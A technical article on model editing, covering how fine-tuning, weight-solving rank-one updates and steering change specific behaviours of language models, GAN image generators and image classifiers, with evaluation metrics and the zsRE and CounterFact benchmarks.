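# Model editing: locating and rewriting behaviour inside trained neural networks

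## What model editing is and how an edit is judged

Model editing means changing one chosen behaviour of a trained neural network while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged, without retraining it from scratch. The behaviour might be a fact that a language model gives in answer to a question, or the way an image generator draws a certain kind of building. An *edit* is one requested change together with the alteration to the network that produces it. Research under this name dates from about 2020, and the early work dealt with images as much as text. Most of the field now focuses on language models, because their facts go out of date and some were wrong to begin with.

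### Networks and how they learn

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. A typical layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The numbers in the matrices are the *weights*, or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. The vectors passed between layers are the *activations*, which the network computes afresh for each input, while the weights stay the same.

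Training sets a network's weights by reducing a loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. The *gradient* of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights a small step against the gradient, then repeats this many times with other examples. *Fine-tuning* is further training of this kind on an already trained model, usually with far fewer examples.

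A common type of image generator is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which is trained as a pair of networks. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator learns to tell these pictures from real photographs. Training adjusts the generator's weights to make the discriminator fail. After training, only the generator is used. Most of its layers are convolutions, which apply the same weights at every location of a grid. Their activations form a coarse map of the picture, which later layers enlarge and fill with detail. Because the weights are shared, changing one affects every place where the same pattern of activations occurs, in any picture.

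An image classifier takes in a picture, reduces it layer by layer to a single vector, and uses that vector to compute a score for each possible class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Training rewards only the correct label, so if most snowmobiles in the training photographs were on snow, the network can learn to rely on the snow and may then fail to recognize a snowmobile in a garage.

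Language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, the hidden state, for each position in the text. Each layer adds two things to that vector. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

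The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions; in GPT-style models these are only the earlier ones. The term $m$ comes from the MLP layer, which processes each position on its own through two weight matrices:

$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{fc}\,\gamma\!\left(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)}\right)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity and $\gamma$ rescales the vector. The model uses the final hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. Many editing methods for language models change only $W_{proj}$, in one or a few layers.

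### A prime minister out of date

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a language model trained in 2019, which might rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson when asked who the prime minister of the UK is. Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer in that office on 20 July 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andy Burnham becomes the U.K.'s seventh prime minister in a decade* (2026). A model whose training data stopped before that summer will tend to answer "Keir Starmer". Model editing aims to make it answer "Andy Burnham", however the question is worded, without changing its answers about India or football.

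Retraining the whole model on newer text would bring in the new name. But De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) observed in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* that few organisations can afford to repeat the training of a large language model. Those that can would have to pay again after the next change of government. The paper adds that a company may have studied and tested a model's predictions at length before relying on them, so keeping the unrelated ones fixed is a requirement in its own right. Retraining produces a different model, so the company would have to start that checking over.

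Fine-tuning on the single corrected question is cheap by comparison, and a little algebra shows what tends to go wrong. Take one weight matrix $W$ and one position in the text. The question sends an activation $u$ into the matrix. The gradient of the loss is then $\delta u^\top$, the outer product of two vectors (every entry of one times every entry of the other), where $\delta$ records how the loss responds to the matrix's output. One training step of size $\eta$ replaces $W$ with $W - \eta\,\delta u^\top$. For some other question, with activation $u'$, the output of the matrix moves by

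$$-\eta\,\delta\,(u^\top u')$$

The disturbance thus grows with the overlap between $u$ and $u'$. A question about the German chancellor may share much of its activation with the one about the British prime minister, in which case its answer also shifts towards "Andy Burnham". A rewording of the original question may have a rather different activation, so that its answer hardly changes. The loss contains only the original question, so it corrects neither error. Real fine-tuning takes many such steps through many layers, which makes the effect more complicated but does not remove its cause.

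De Cao and colleagues measured both failures. They trained BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, to check facts. When they then edited it by fine-tuning only the first layer, every edit succeeded, but the new verdict carried over to just 42% of paraphrases. When they fine-tuned all the layers of a similar-sized question-answering model, every edit again succeeded and the new answers mostly carried over to paraphrases, but the model kept only 68% of its other answers. Limiting the size of the weight change does not protect the other answers, because a small change in the weights can produce a large change in the output. A version of their own editor that limited only the size of the weight change preserved fewer than half of the other predictions.

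Fine-tuning's poor reputation may partly come from how researchers ran it. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, noticed that editing studies usually trained on one correction until the model learned it, then moved to the next without returning to earlier ones, so later corrections overwrote them. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole list repeatedly. With 1,000 corrections and the best of four fine-tuning methods, switching to repeated passes alone raised the share of corrected questions that the model answered as intended from 75% to nearly 100% on LLaMA-3-8B, and from 41% to 100% on Mistral-7B. Two of the four methods stayed near zero under both procedures, which Yang and colleagues attribute to other features of those methods' design. The two procedures are identical for a single correction, so the finding applies to long lists of edits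 and does not solve the problem of fine-tuning on a single example.

### Edits, prompts and steering

A model can be made to answer "Andy Burnham" without changing its weights. The simplest way is to put the news in the prompt, but the effect lasts only as long as the news remains in the input. Retrieval-augmented generation automates this by searching a store of documents and adding the relevant ones to the prompt. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, distinguish retrieval-augmented generation from editing because it does not update the knowledge inside the model.

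Activation steering intervenes one step further in, on the model's activations. An engineer runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones, and takes the average difference between their activations as a vector $v$. The engineer then adds a multiple of $v$ to the output of a block while the model is running, which *Steer2Edit* (2026) writes as $h \leftarrow h + \gamma v$, where $\gamma$ now stands for the steering strength. The method suits broad properties such as tone or a tendency to refuse requests. It takes little compute and is easy to undo, but *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) points out that the vector acts on every input, not only where it is relevant.

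A weight edit can be more selective. Each column of $W_{proj}$ is a fixed direction that one neuron of the MLP layer adds to the hidden state in proportion to that neuron's activation. *Scalpel and Brush* explains that rewriting the column therefore amounts to adding a steering vector that is active only when the neuron is. The edit also persists in every copy of the edited weights and takes up no room in the prompt. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a continuum from volatile prompts through transient activation vectors to lasting weights, and proposes a way to turn prompts into weights.

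### Reliability, generality and locality

Researchers judge an edit by three criteria. *Reliability* is how often the edited model gives the new output on the input the edit targeted. *Generality* is how often it also does so on equivalent inputs, such as rephrased questions or other images of the same concept. *Locality* is how well the edit preserves the model's behaviour on unrelated inputs.

In the formulas, $f_0$ is the original model and $f_e$ is the edited one. Edit $i$ of $N$ has an input $x_i$, a new answer $y_i$, a rewording $x_i'$ of that input, and an unrelated input $z_i$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

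$$\text{Reliability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f_e(x_i)=y_i\right]$$

$$\text{Generality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f_e(x_i')=y_i\right]$$

$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f_e(z_i)=f_0(z_i)\right]$$

*HoReN* (2026) uses formulas of this form, except that it scores locality token by token. Mitchell and colleagues use an even finer measure of locality: the difference between the original and edited models' full probability distributions, which includes changes in confidence even when the top answer stays the same.

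In the running example, $x$ is "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and $y$ is "Andy Burnham". The edit is reliable if the model now answers $x$ with $y$, and general if it also gives $y$ for "Who is the UK PM?" To test locality, one might ask who the prime minister of India is. Mitchell and colleagues ran nearly the same test on T5-small, a small question-answering model. After they used their own method to change the answer from May to Johnson, the model also answered the reworded question with Johnson, and its answer for India was still Narendra Modi. But when they changed the president of Mexico to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, the model also named him as vice president.

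Locality measures whether an edit leaves the model's answers to unrelated questions unchanged, whether or not those answers were correct. Before any edit, T5-small answered "Who is India's PM?" with Satya Pal Malik, who never held the office. An edit to its answer about Britain's prime minister that left this mistake unchanged would get a perfect locality score.

None of the scores means much alone. A model that replied "Andy Burnham" to everything would score perfectly on reliability and generality, and an unedited model scores perfectly on locality. *HoReN* therefore reports the geometric mean of the three scores, which is zero if any of them is zero. Deciding which inputs an edit should change also takes some judgement. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) calls these inputs the editing scope. "Who lives at 10 Downing Street?" surely falls within it, but the usual tests of generality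 consist of rewordings of the original prompt.

The vocabulary varies from paper to paper. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) lists efficacy, paraphrase and specificity as other names for reliability, generality and locality. De Cao and colleagues used "generality" to mean that a method works on models nobody had prepared for editing, and their definition of "reliability" included leaving other facts unchanged.

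### The two standard test sets

Most of the published scores for language models come from two collections of edits, zsRE and CounterFact.

zsRE began as something else. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, wanted to train systems to pull facts out of sentences. They paid crowd workers to write question templates for relations in the Wikidata database, such as "What is x's alma mater?", and kept 1,192 templates covering 120 relations. Filling in the names gave more than 30 million examples. De Cao and colleagues reused the questions without the sentences, so that a model had to answer from its weights, and chose the set because it came with several human wordings of each question. Mitchell and colleagues then attached an unrelated question to each record to test locality.

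Meng and colleagues built CounterFact in 2022 because they found zsRE too easy. Each of CounterFact's 21,919 records gives a false fact to insert into the model. A true correction may already have a fairly high probability before the edit, but a false one generally starts with a low probability, so the edit's effect is clearer. Each record also has two rewordings and ten *neighbourhood prompts* about other subjects, for which the old answer is correct and should not change. Further prompts call for longer passages, to test whether the new fact appears in free text.

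| | zsRE record | CounterFact record |
|---|---|---|
| Input to edit | What year was Panzer 58 commissioned? | The headquarters of Gazi University is in |
| New answer | 1958 (true) | Glasgow (false; the old answer is Ankara) |
| Rewording | What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58? | Gazi University is headquartered in |
| Should not change | When did the wave hill walk off end | The headquarter of Turkish Red Crescent is located in |

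The two benchmarks also score edits differently. On zsRE the new answer has to be the model's top choice. On CounterFact it only has to become more probable than the old one, and on neighbourhood prompts the old answer has to stay more probable. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, already gives the false new answer a higher probability than the old one in 22% of CounterFact cases.

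Locality scores depend heavily on which unrelated inputs are tested. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL on single edits from zsRE and CounterFact. On zsRE, accuracy on the unrelated questions fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact, the share of neighbourhood prompts on which the old answer stayed ahead fell from 78% to 40%. An edit that moves one subject from Ankara to Glasgow may wrongly move others too, and a random question about an Australian strike is unlikely to reveal this. The same problem weakens the renewed case for fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues scored their comparison on reliability, generality and general ability. When *KLOD* (2026) added locality, Yang and colleagues' improved method kept its high scores on reliability and generality, but its locality collapsed on CounterFact.

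### Ways to make an edit

One family of methods treats a layer as a store that returns a particular vector for a given activation. These methods solve for a new weight matrix that returns a different vector for that activation and changes the outputs for other activations as little as possible. Wang and colleagues trace the idea to work on GANs, and Meng and colleagues applied it to language models.

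Another approach trains a second network, called a *hypernetwork*, to output the change to the first network's weights. De Cao and colleagues built an editor of this kind, as did Mitchell and colleagues, whose editor converts the ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a better-behaved one. Editable Training, a 2020 method, instead trained the model itself to be easy to correct. Mazzia and colleagues credit it with first stating the editing problem.

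A correction can also leave the original weights unchanged and use a stored example or a few added neurons to change the answer only when a question falls within the edit's scope. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024) classes such methods as parameter-preserving, together with prompting, which shows how loosely some authors define the field.

The remaining approach is to edit parts of the network that a person can interpret. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) trains a model whose units are sparse and sharply defined from the start, and edits them by changing the weights instead of holding the units at a fixed value while the model runs. These families overlap. *Steer2Edit* starts with a steering vector, which is an interpretable direction, and converts it into weight changes. Each change is the outer product of two vectors, the same form as the solved-for edits.

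## Rewriting a rule in an image generator with a rank-one update

Solving for a new weight matrix began with work on image generators. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) wanted to change every picture a trained GAN generates, whereas an ordinary image editor changes one picture at a time. For example, they altered a horse generator so that its horses wore hats, although no horse in the training photographs wore one. They treated one layer as a memory and overwrote an entry in it. Researchers have since applied the same update to image classifiers and language models.

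### Switching units off

Two years earlier, in *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) had looked for the parts of a generator that draw particular objects. They examined *units*, the individual channels of a convolutional layer, each of which is a map with a single number at each location. They enlarged each unit's map to the size of the picture, kept the regions where the unit was most active, and compared these with the objects found there by a segmentation network, which labels every pixel. Many units matched one kind of object. In a generator of dining rooms, one unit's active regions matched tables of many colours and shapes, seen from many viewpoints. The overlap between the regions and the tables was 34% of the area covered by either.

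A match of this kind does not prove that the unit causes the table, so the team also forced chosen units to zero, or to a fixed high value, and measured how much of the object disappeared or appeared. Zeroing 20 of the 512 units in one layer of a conference-room generator removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 they chose. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely vanished. The team guessed that the generator had learned that some objects are optional but a conference room always has chairs.

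Zeroing units could also make a generator's pictures more realistic. A person needed about ten minutes to pick out 20 units that were active on visible glitches. The team took pictures that strongly activated these units and measured their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower for more realistic ones. Zeroing the 20 units lowered the distance from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random units gave 43.17.

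When the team switched on the door units at one spot on a building, a door appeared there in a size and style that suited the building. No door appeared when they did this in the sky or on a tree, because later layers suppressed the signal. According to MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art*, Bau compared this to an "if" statement in a program and began to search the layers for where such a condition might be stored. Setting a unit by hand overrides one signal but does not change the condition. Changing the condition requires changing the weights that connect a situation to what the network draws in it.

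### A layer as a memory

An *associative memory* is a matrix that stores pairs of vectors. Multiplying the matrix $W$ by a *key* $k_i$ returns the associated *value* $v_i$, at least approximately:

$$v_i \approx W k_i$$

Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, and Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, proposed such memories independently. Kohonen's matrix is, up to a constant, the sum of the outer products of all the pairs, $W=\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$. Suppose the keys have length one. Multiplying by one of them, $k_j$, then gives

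$$Wk_j = v_j + \sum_{i\neq j} v_i\,(k_i^\top k_j)$$

If the keys are all at right angles to each other, the sum on the right is zero and recall is perfect. If they aren't, other values get mixed into the answer, which Kohonen called crosstalk. Its size depends on how much the keys overlap, and the same overlap makes fine-tuning on one question disturb the answers to others.

Keys with $N$ entries allow at most $N$ directions at right angles, so this scheme fills up quickly. Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973), in *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*, chose the matrix differently, by minimizing the total squared error over all the pairs:

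$$W_0=\arg\min_W \sum_i \|v_i-Wk_i\|^2$$

The matrix now returns every stored value exactly, as long as no key is a weighted sum of the others. When there are too many keys for that to hold, it returns approximate values with the smallest possible total squared error.

Bau and colleagues treat a convolutional layer as a memory that maps keys to values. For example, a layer might turn 512 channels into 256 with a three-by-three filter. The 512 numbers that enter at one location are the key. The weights turn them into 256 numbers for each of nine cells, 2,304 in all, and this small patch is the value. The layer's output is the sum of the overlapping patches from all locations. This is the same calculation as before, with the weights rearranged into a matrix of 2,304 rows and 512 columns. In a generator trained on churches, the same key matches similar places in many pictures, and when the later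 layers render its value alone, they produce a small piece of the scene.

Nobody explicitly stored these pairs in the network, but Bau and colleagues hypothesise that training leaves each layer close to the best least-squares memory for the associations it has to make. This hypothesis also requires neighbouring locations to act more or less independently. To find suitable layers, they cut patches out of a layer's activations, rendered each patch by itself, and compared the results with crops from whole pictures. In the two generators they edited, the layers that best met the requirement were layers 6 to 11 of StyleGAN2 and layer 4 onward in the older Progressive GAN.

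### Deriving the update

Put the stored keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and their values as the columns of $V$. The matrix $W_0$ that minimizes the squared error makes the gradient of that error zero, which gives the *normal equation*:

$$W_0KK^\top = VK^\top$$

Now suppose that the key $k_*$ should return a new value $v_*$. The new matrix should meet this demand exactly and otherwise keep the error on the stored pairs as small as it can:

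$$W_1=\arg\min_W \|V-WK\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad W_1k_*=v_*$$

The old pair for $k_*$ may stay in the list. The constraint fixes the error on it, so it has no influence on the choice. The standard tool for such a problem is a Lagrange multiplier for each entry of $v_*$. Collected in a column vector $\Lambda$, with constant factors absorbed, the multipliers add one term to the normal equation:

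$$W_1KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $VK^\top$. Writing $C=KK^\top$ leaves

$$(W_1-W_0)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$$

and, because $C$ is symmetric, multiplying by its inverse gives

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

The demand $W_1k_*=v_*$ then settles the multipliers:

$$\Lambda=\frac{v_*-W_0k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The change to the matrix is the outer product of two vectors, which makes it a *rank-one update*. Every row of the matrix moves along the same direction, $d=C^{-1}k_*$, by an amount that $\Lambda$ specifies. The stored values no longer appear in the formula, so an editor needs to know how the keys are distributed but not what the memory returns for them. The new value affects only $\Lambda$.

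The matrix $C$ records how strongly the keys extend in each direction and which of their entries vary together. Its role is easiest to see from the effect of the edit on some other key $k'$, whose output moves by

$$\Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1}k')$$

For a gradient step on a single example, the corresponding factor is the plain overlap $k_*^\top k'$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ weakens the update in directions that many keys share and strengthens it in directions distinctive of $k_*$. This is equivalent to measuring overlap after whitening the keys, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. Of all the changes that give $k_*$ its new value, the update with $C^{-1}$ has the smallest total squared effect on the stored keys.

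A generator has no finite list of keys, so Bau and colleagues compute $C$ from the statistics of the features that reach the layer when the generator produces its usual range of images. They compute $C$ once for the layer and reuse it for every edit.

### The update in two dimensions

Let $W$ have a single row, $(1, 2)$, so that each value is one number. $W$ returns 1 for the key $(1,0)$ and 3 for the key $(1,1)$. We want it to return 5 for $(1,0)$.

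Summing the outer products of the two keys with themselves gives

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}k_*=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The output for $(1,0)$ has to rise by 4, so $\Lambda=4$ and the new matrix is $(1,2)+4\,(1,-1)=(5,-2)$. It returns 5 for the first key and still returns $5-2=3$ for the second. The second value does not change because the direction $(1,-1)$ is at right angles to $(1,1)$. A change along the first key instead gives $(1,2)+4\,(1,0)=(5,2)$, which also returns 5 for the first key but raises the second value from 3 to 7.

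Now add a third stored pair, the key $(0,1)$ with value 2, which the original matrix also returns correctly. With three keys

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}k_*=\begin{pmatrix}2/3\\-1/3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Lambda=6$$

and the best edit is $(5,0)$.

| Key | Original $(1,2)$ | $C$ from two keys: $(5,-2)$ | Along the key: $(5,2)$ | $C$ from three keys: $(5,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
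| $(1,0)$, to become 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| $(1,1)$, to stay 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| $(0,1)$, to stay 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Squared damage | – | 16 | 16 | 8 |

No edit can bring the total damage below 8. The key $(1,1)$ is the sum of the other two, so any matrix must map it to the sum of their values. If $(1,0)$ returns 5 and $(0,1)$ returns 2, then $(1,1)$ must return 7. The formula spreads the unavoidable damage so that the total is as small as possible. The $(5,-2)$ column shows that when $C$ leaves out a key that matters, an edit that is perfect on the two known pairs can do as much total damage as the naive one.

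The same choice arises in some recent language models, which write to explicit matrix memories as they process text. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5 use a design called Gated DeltaNet, which writes each new pair along its key. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) notes that later writes to this type of memory can disturb earlier pairs whose keys overlap with the new ones. In *Preconditioned DeltaNet*, Tumma, Loo and Rus (2026) multiplied the key by an approximate $C^{-1}$ before writing, which improved recall and language modelling.

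### From a matrix to a working layer

A real layer also adds biases, applies its nonlinear function and rescales the result, and in StyleGAN2 the random input adjusts the weights for each picture. With these steps included, the layer computes some function $f(k;W)$, and no formula gives $\Lambda$ directly. Bau and colleagues keep the direction $d=C^{-1}k_*$ from the linear case and search for the multiplier by gradient descent:

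$$\Lambda_1=\arg\min_{\Lambda}\left\|v_*-f(k_*;\,W_0+\Lambda d^\top)\right\|$$

The direction $d$ determines which inputs the edit affects. The nonlinear steps come after the multiplication by $W$, so they do not change how much an input overlaps with $d$.

An object such as a hat covers many locations, each with its own key. The method then allows one direction per key, which gives the update a higher rank. To keep the edit specific, the team whitens the keys and keeps only the few directions along which the selected keys are largest, although one direction was often enough.

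In their main experiments, the team let gradient descent change all the weights of the layer and projected the change back onto the allowed directions after every ten steps, rather than optimizing $\Lambda$ itself. The two procedures solve the same problem in theory, but the comparisons with baselines show that the projected version disturbed the rest of the picture much less.

### Copy, paste and context

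The formula needs a key, a value and a direction, which a user who wants to put hats on horses does not have. Bau and colleagues built an interface that obtains them from three gestures the user makes on generated pictures.

1. *Copy*: the user brushes over an object in one picture, for example the helmet of a rider. The features that the chosen layer produces there become the new value.
2. *Paste*: the user places the copy in another picture, on the head of a horse. The features entering the layer at that spot are the key that should return the new value.
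3. *Context*: the user marks the same kind of place in a few more pictures, such as the heads of four other horses. Their keys determine the direction $d$.

The system then changes the weights, which takes about eight seconds on one graphics card. From then on the generator draws hats on horses in many poses and settings, including horses the user never saw. In his talk *Rewriting Generative Networks* (2020), Bau described the direction as the rule and the copy-and-paste example as the goal.

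Software can choose which rule to change instead of leaving the choice to the user. In *CreativeGAN*, Rashad, Ahmed and Heyrani Nobari (2021) trained a StyleGAN2 on pictures of bicycles and automatically detected unusual generated bicycles and the parts that made them unusual. They then used the rewriting method to spread those parts, such as an odd frame or handlebar, to other designs.

### Domes, trees and smiles

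The team measured three edits. In a generator of churches, they replaced domes with pointed spires in one edit and with trees in another. In a generator of faces, they replaced closed lips with an open-mouthed smile. They generated 10,000 images for each edit. For the churches, a segmentation network counted the dome pixels that had turned into the intended category. For the faces, a classifier counted smiles.

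To measure damage, they masked out the dome or the mouth and compared the rest of the picture before and after the edit using LPIPS, a measure of visible difference that is zero for identical images. The baselines included fine-tuning all the weights on the edited examples and Neural Best-Buddies, an image-alignment method that finds matching points in two pictures and copies the edited pixels across without changing the generator.

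| Method | Spires: dome pixels changed | Damage | Trees: dome pixels changed | Damage | Faces smiling | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained edit, by projection | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 | 84.4% | 0.04 |
| Same, optimizing $\Lambda$ directly | 80.0% | 0.10 | 59.4% | 0.13 | 87.4% | 0.14 |
| Same as first row, context from one picture | 90.1% | 0.04 | 39.7% | 0.03 | 82.1% | 0.05 |
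| One layer, any direction | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 | 90.9% | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 | 85.8% | 0.40 |
| Copying pixels by alignment | 70.0% | 0.08 | 46.4% | 0.09 | 94.8% | 0.32 |

The spires are the clearest success. The constrained edit changed more than twice as many dome pixels as fine-tuning and did about one eighteenth of the damage. In paired comparisons of the spire pictures, human judges found the fine-tuned version more realistic only 27% of the time. But they preferred the unedited churches to the rewritten ones in 64% of comparisons, so the edit did some visible harm.

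Replacing the domes on towers with trees was harder. The rank-one update turned less than half of the dome area into tree. Copying pixels converted nearly as much but disturbed the surroundings three times as much as the rank-one update did. Directly optimizing $\Lambda$ converted more of the domes but disturbed the surroundings about four times as much.

Every baseline in the table produced more smiles than the constrained edit. The scores overstate the effect of every method, because 78.4% of the unmodified generator's faces were already smiling. The constrained edit added six percentage points, fine-tuning a little over seven, and copying pixels about sixteen. But fine-tuning did ten times as much damage outside the mouth as the constrained edit. Judges rated the faces from the constrained edit about as realistic as unedited ones and preferred the fine-tuned faces in only 9% of comparisons.

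The constrained edit restricts both the layer and the direction of the change. The row for one layer with any direction separates the two effects. Limiting fine-tuning to one layer roughly doubled the share of dome pixels that became spires, but it hardly reduced the damage on that edit and increased it on the tree edit. Most of the gain in locality came from restricting the direction. However, none of the variants moves the weights along the raw key, so the comparison does not show how much of that gain is due to $C^{-1}$ and how much to allowing only a few directions of any kind.

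### Watermarks and reflections

The church generator had learned from its training photographs to sometimes draw text that looked like a picture agency's watermark, either across the middle or along the bottom of the image. Bau and colleagues used this fault to compare the rank-one update directly with zeroing units. They marked the text in ten generated pictures and ranked the units by how strongly each matched the marked regions.

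| Edit | Middle watermarks in 1,000 pictures | Bottom watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| Zeroing 30 units | 0 | 6 |
| Zeroing 60 units | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one update | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing 60 units also began to alter the churches themselves. The rank-one update took its direction $d$ from the ten marked pictures, and its target was a single picture from which zeroing 30 units had removed the text. Although that target came from zeroing, the update removed watermarks that zeroing had left in place, and it changed little else in the picture. A unit is one coordinate axis of the layer's activations, while $d$ can point in any direction. The result suggests that the condition for drawing a watermark lay along a direction that no small set of axes captured well.

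The last experiment concerns a relation between two distant parts of a picture. A Progressive GAN trained on kitchens draws bright reflections on a table when there is a window in the wall. Adding a window by activating window units also adds the reflections. The team generated 15 kitchens twice, once with windows and once without, and a user marked where the reflected light differed. They then trained one layer to produce dark tables in the rooms with windows and bright tables in the rooms without, reducing the change to rank one every ten steps. They repeated this for each layer and kept layer 6, which had the lowest loss. In the edited generator, adding a window dimmed the table.

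The evidence for this example consists of sample pictures, without a count of successes or a measure of damage. The pictures show that a rank-one change can reverse the relation. However, the direction of the change was learned in training rather than computed from $C^{-1}k_*$, so the example does not test whether the memory formula predicts which rank-one change will reverse it.

### How rules are stored

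On their project page, Bau and colleagues state the strongest form of their hypothesis, that one rule corresponds to one line of memory, which an editor can overwrite freely. Several results fit this well. One example and a few marked places were enough to change how the generator drew a whole class of objects. The change fit the pose and setting of each new picture, which copied pixels could not do reliably. The same narrow kind of update could add an object, remove one or reverse a relation.

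Some changes need more than a rank-one update. Rank one was enough to turn domes into trees, but turning them into spires took rank ten, as did removing the trees in front of buildings. Removing glasses from faces took rank three, and even then some of the glasses' side arms remained, as did the distortion that the lenses had caused around the eyes. What a person sees as a single rule may be stored as several entries in the network, and some of its consequences may lie in other layers.

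The researchers told MIT News that certain changes failed and that some rules seemed impossible to edit. Bau's talk lists the door in the sky, the puzzle that had started the project, as a difficult case. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Bau (2020) wrote of the wider search that "most ideas do not work".

The 2020 method was also limited in changing shapes. In *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*, Wang, Bau and Zhu (2022) let users drag points on about ten generated pictures, for instance to give cats rabbit ears, and then tried to make the generator draw all its cats that way. The 2020 method failed at this with both rank-1 and rank-50 updates because its objective was built for copying and pasting. A new objective that compared whole pictures worked with a rank-50 change to one layer, but lower ranks gave blurred or incomplete shapes.

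The same study weakens the argument for editing only one layer. In StyleGAN generators, the random input to the early layers controls shape and the input to the later layers controls colour and texture. Wang, Bau and Zhu fixed the early input and varied the later one, so each user's edit produced unlimited training examples with the same shape change. With these examples, changing all the weights did about as well as changing one layer, and often better. On the edited parts of the cats, the remaining visual error was 0.28 for all weights and 0.30 for the rank-50 update, compared with 0.53 for the 2020 method. Fine-tuning therefore failed in 2020 at least partly because it had too few examples. A narrow update compensates for having few examples and takes far less space to store, but good generalization does not prove that the rule is located in the edited layer.

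Later work on language models gives another reason to be cautious about inferring where a rule is stored from where an edit succeeds. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that a descendant of the rank-one method could insert facts at nearly any layer of the model GPT-J, and *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) found that edits to several randomly chosen attention heads changed a model's truthfulness equally well. The GAN experiments show that a rank-one change to one layer's weights can change a general behaviour. They don't show whether the original rule is stored in those weights or the edit merely overrides it from there.

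## Correcting an image classifier by changing how it treats a concept

The rank-one update that changed what a generator produces can also change how a classifier labels an image. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras, Bau and colleagues (2021) used it to correct mistakes that occur when something familiar takes an unfamiliar form, such as a road under snow. They changed one layer so that it responded to a snowy road as it already did to a clear one. The usual remedy is to collect photographs of the difficult cases and train on them, but this takes effort, and training on cars in snow may not help with trucks in snow.

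### From a pair of pictures to an edit

Suppose a classifier recognizes vehicles on ordinary roads but often fails when the road is white. The edit has four steps.

1. The user takes a picture $x$ of a vehicle on a clear road and marks the pixels that show the road. The marked area is the *mask*.
2. The user makes an altered copy $x'$ by covering the marked road with a snow texture.
3. The classifier processes both pictures. At the masked locations, the activations that enter the chosen layer for the altered picture are the keys, and the activations that leave it for the original picture are the values.
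4. An optimizer changes the layer's weights so that the snow keys return the road values.

As in the GAN edits, the change has rank one. The main direction of the snow keys and the statistics $C$ of the layer's usual keys determine the direction $d$ of the change. The optimizer searches only for the multiplier $\Lambda$.

This calculation uses no class label. Its target is the network's own response to the clear road, which the unchanged later layers process as before. Fine-tuning on the altered picture needs a label, such as "police van", and training can lower the loss by raising the score for "police van" whenever there is snow. A snowy school bus would then be more likely to be classified as a police van. Raising that score would not help the edit match its target. The edit should also work for the school bus as long as the snow beneath the bus produces keys similar to those in the edited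 picture.

In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its input to its output through a skip connection, which dilutes any change made inside the block. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited only the last convolution of a block and counted the skip connection as part of that layer's output.

### Snowy roads and a paper label

The first practical case used VGG16, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers gathered real photographs of objects from seven classes on snowy roads, including school buses, fire trucks and motor scooters, with about 20 photographs per class but only nine for traffic lights. The edit used one synthetic example, an ImageNet picture of a police van with snow pasted over the road. Police vans were not among the seven classes. The edit reduced errors on several of the classes, while fine-tuning on the same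 example did not improve performance.

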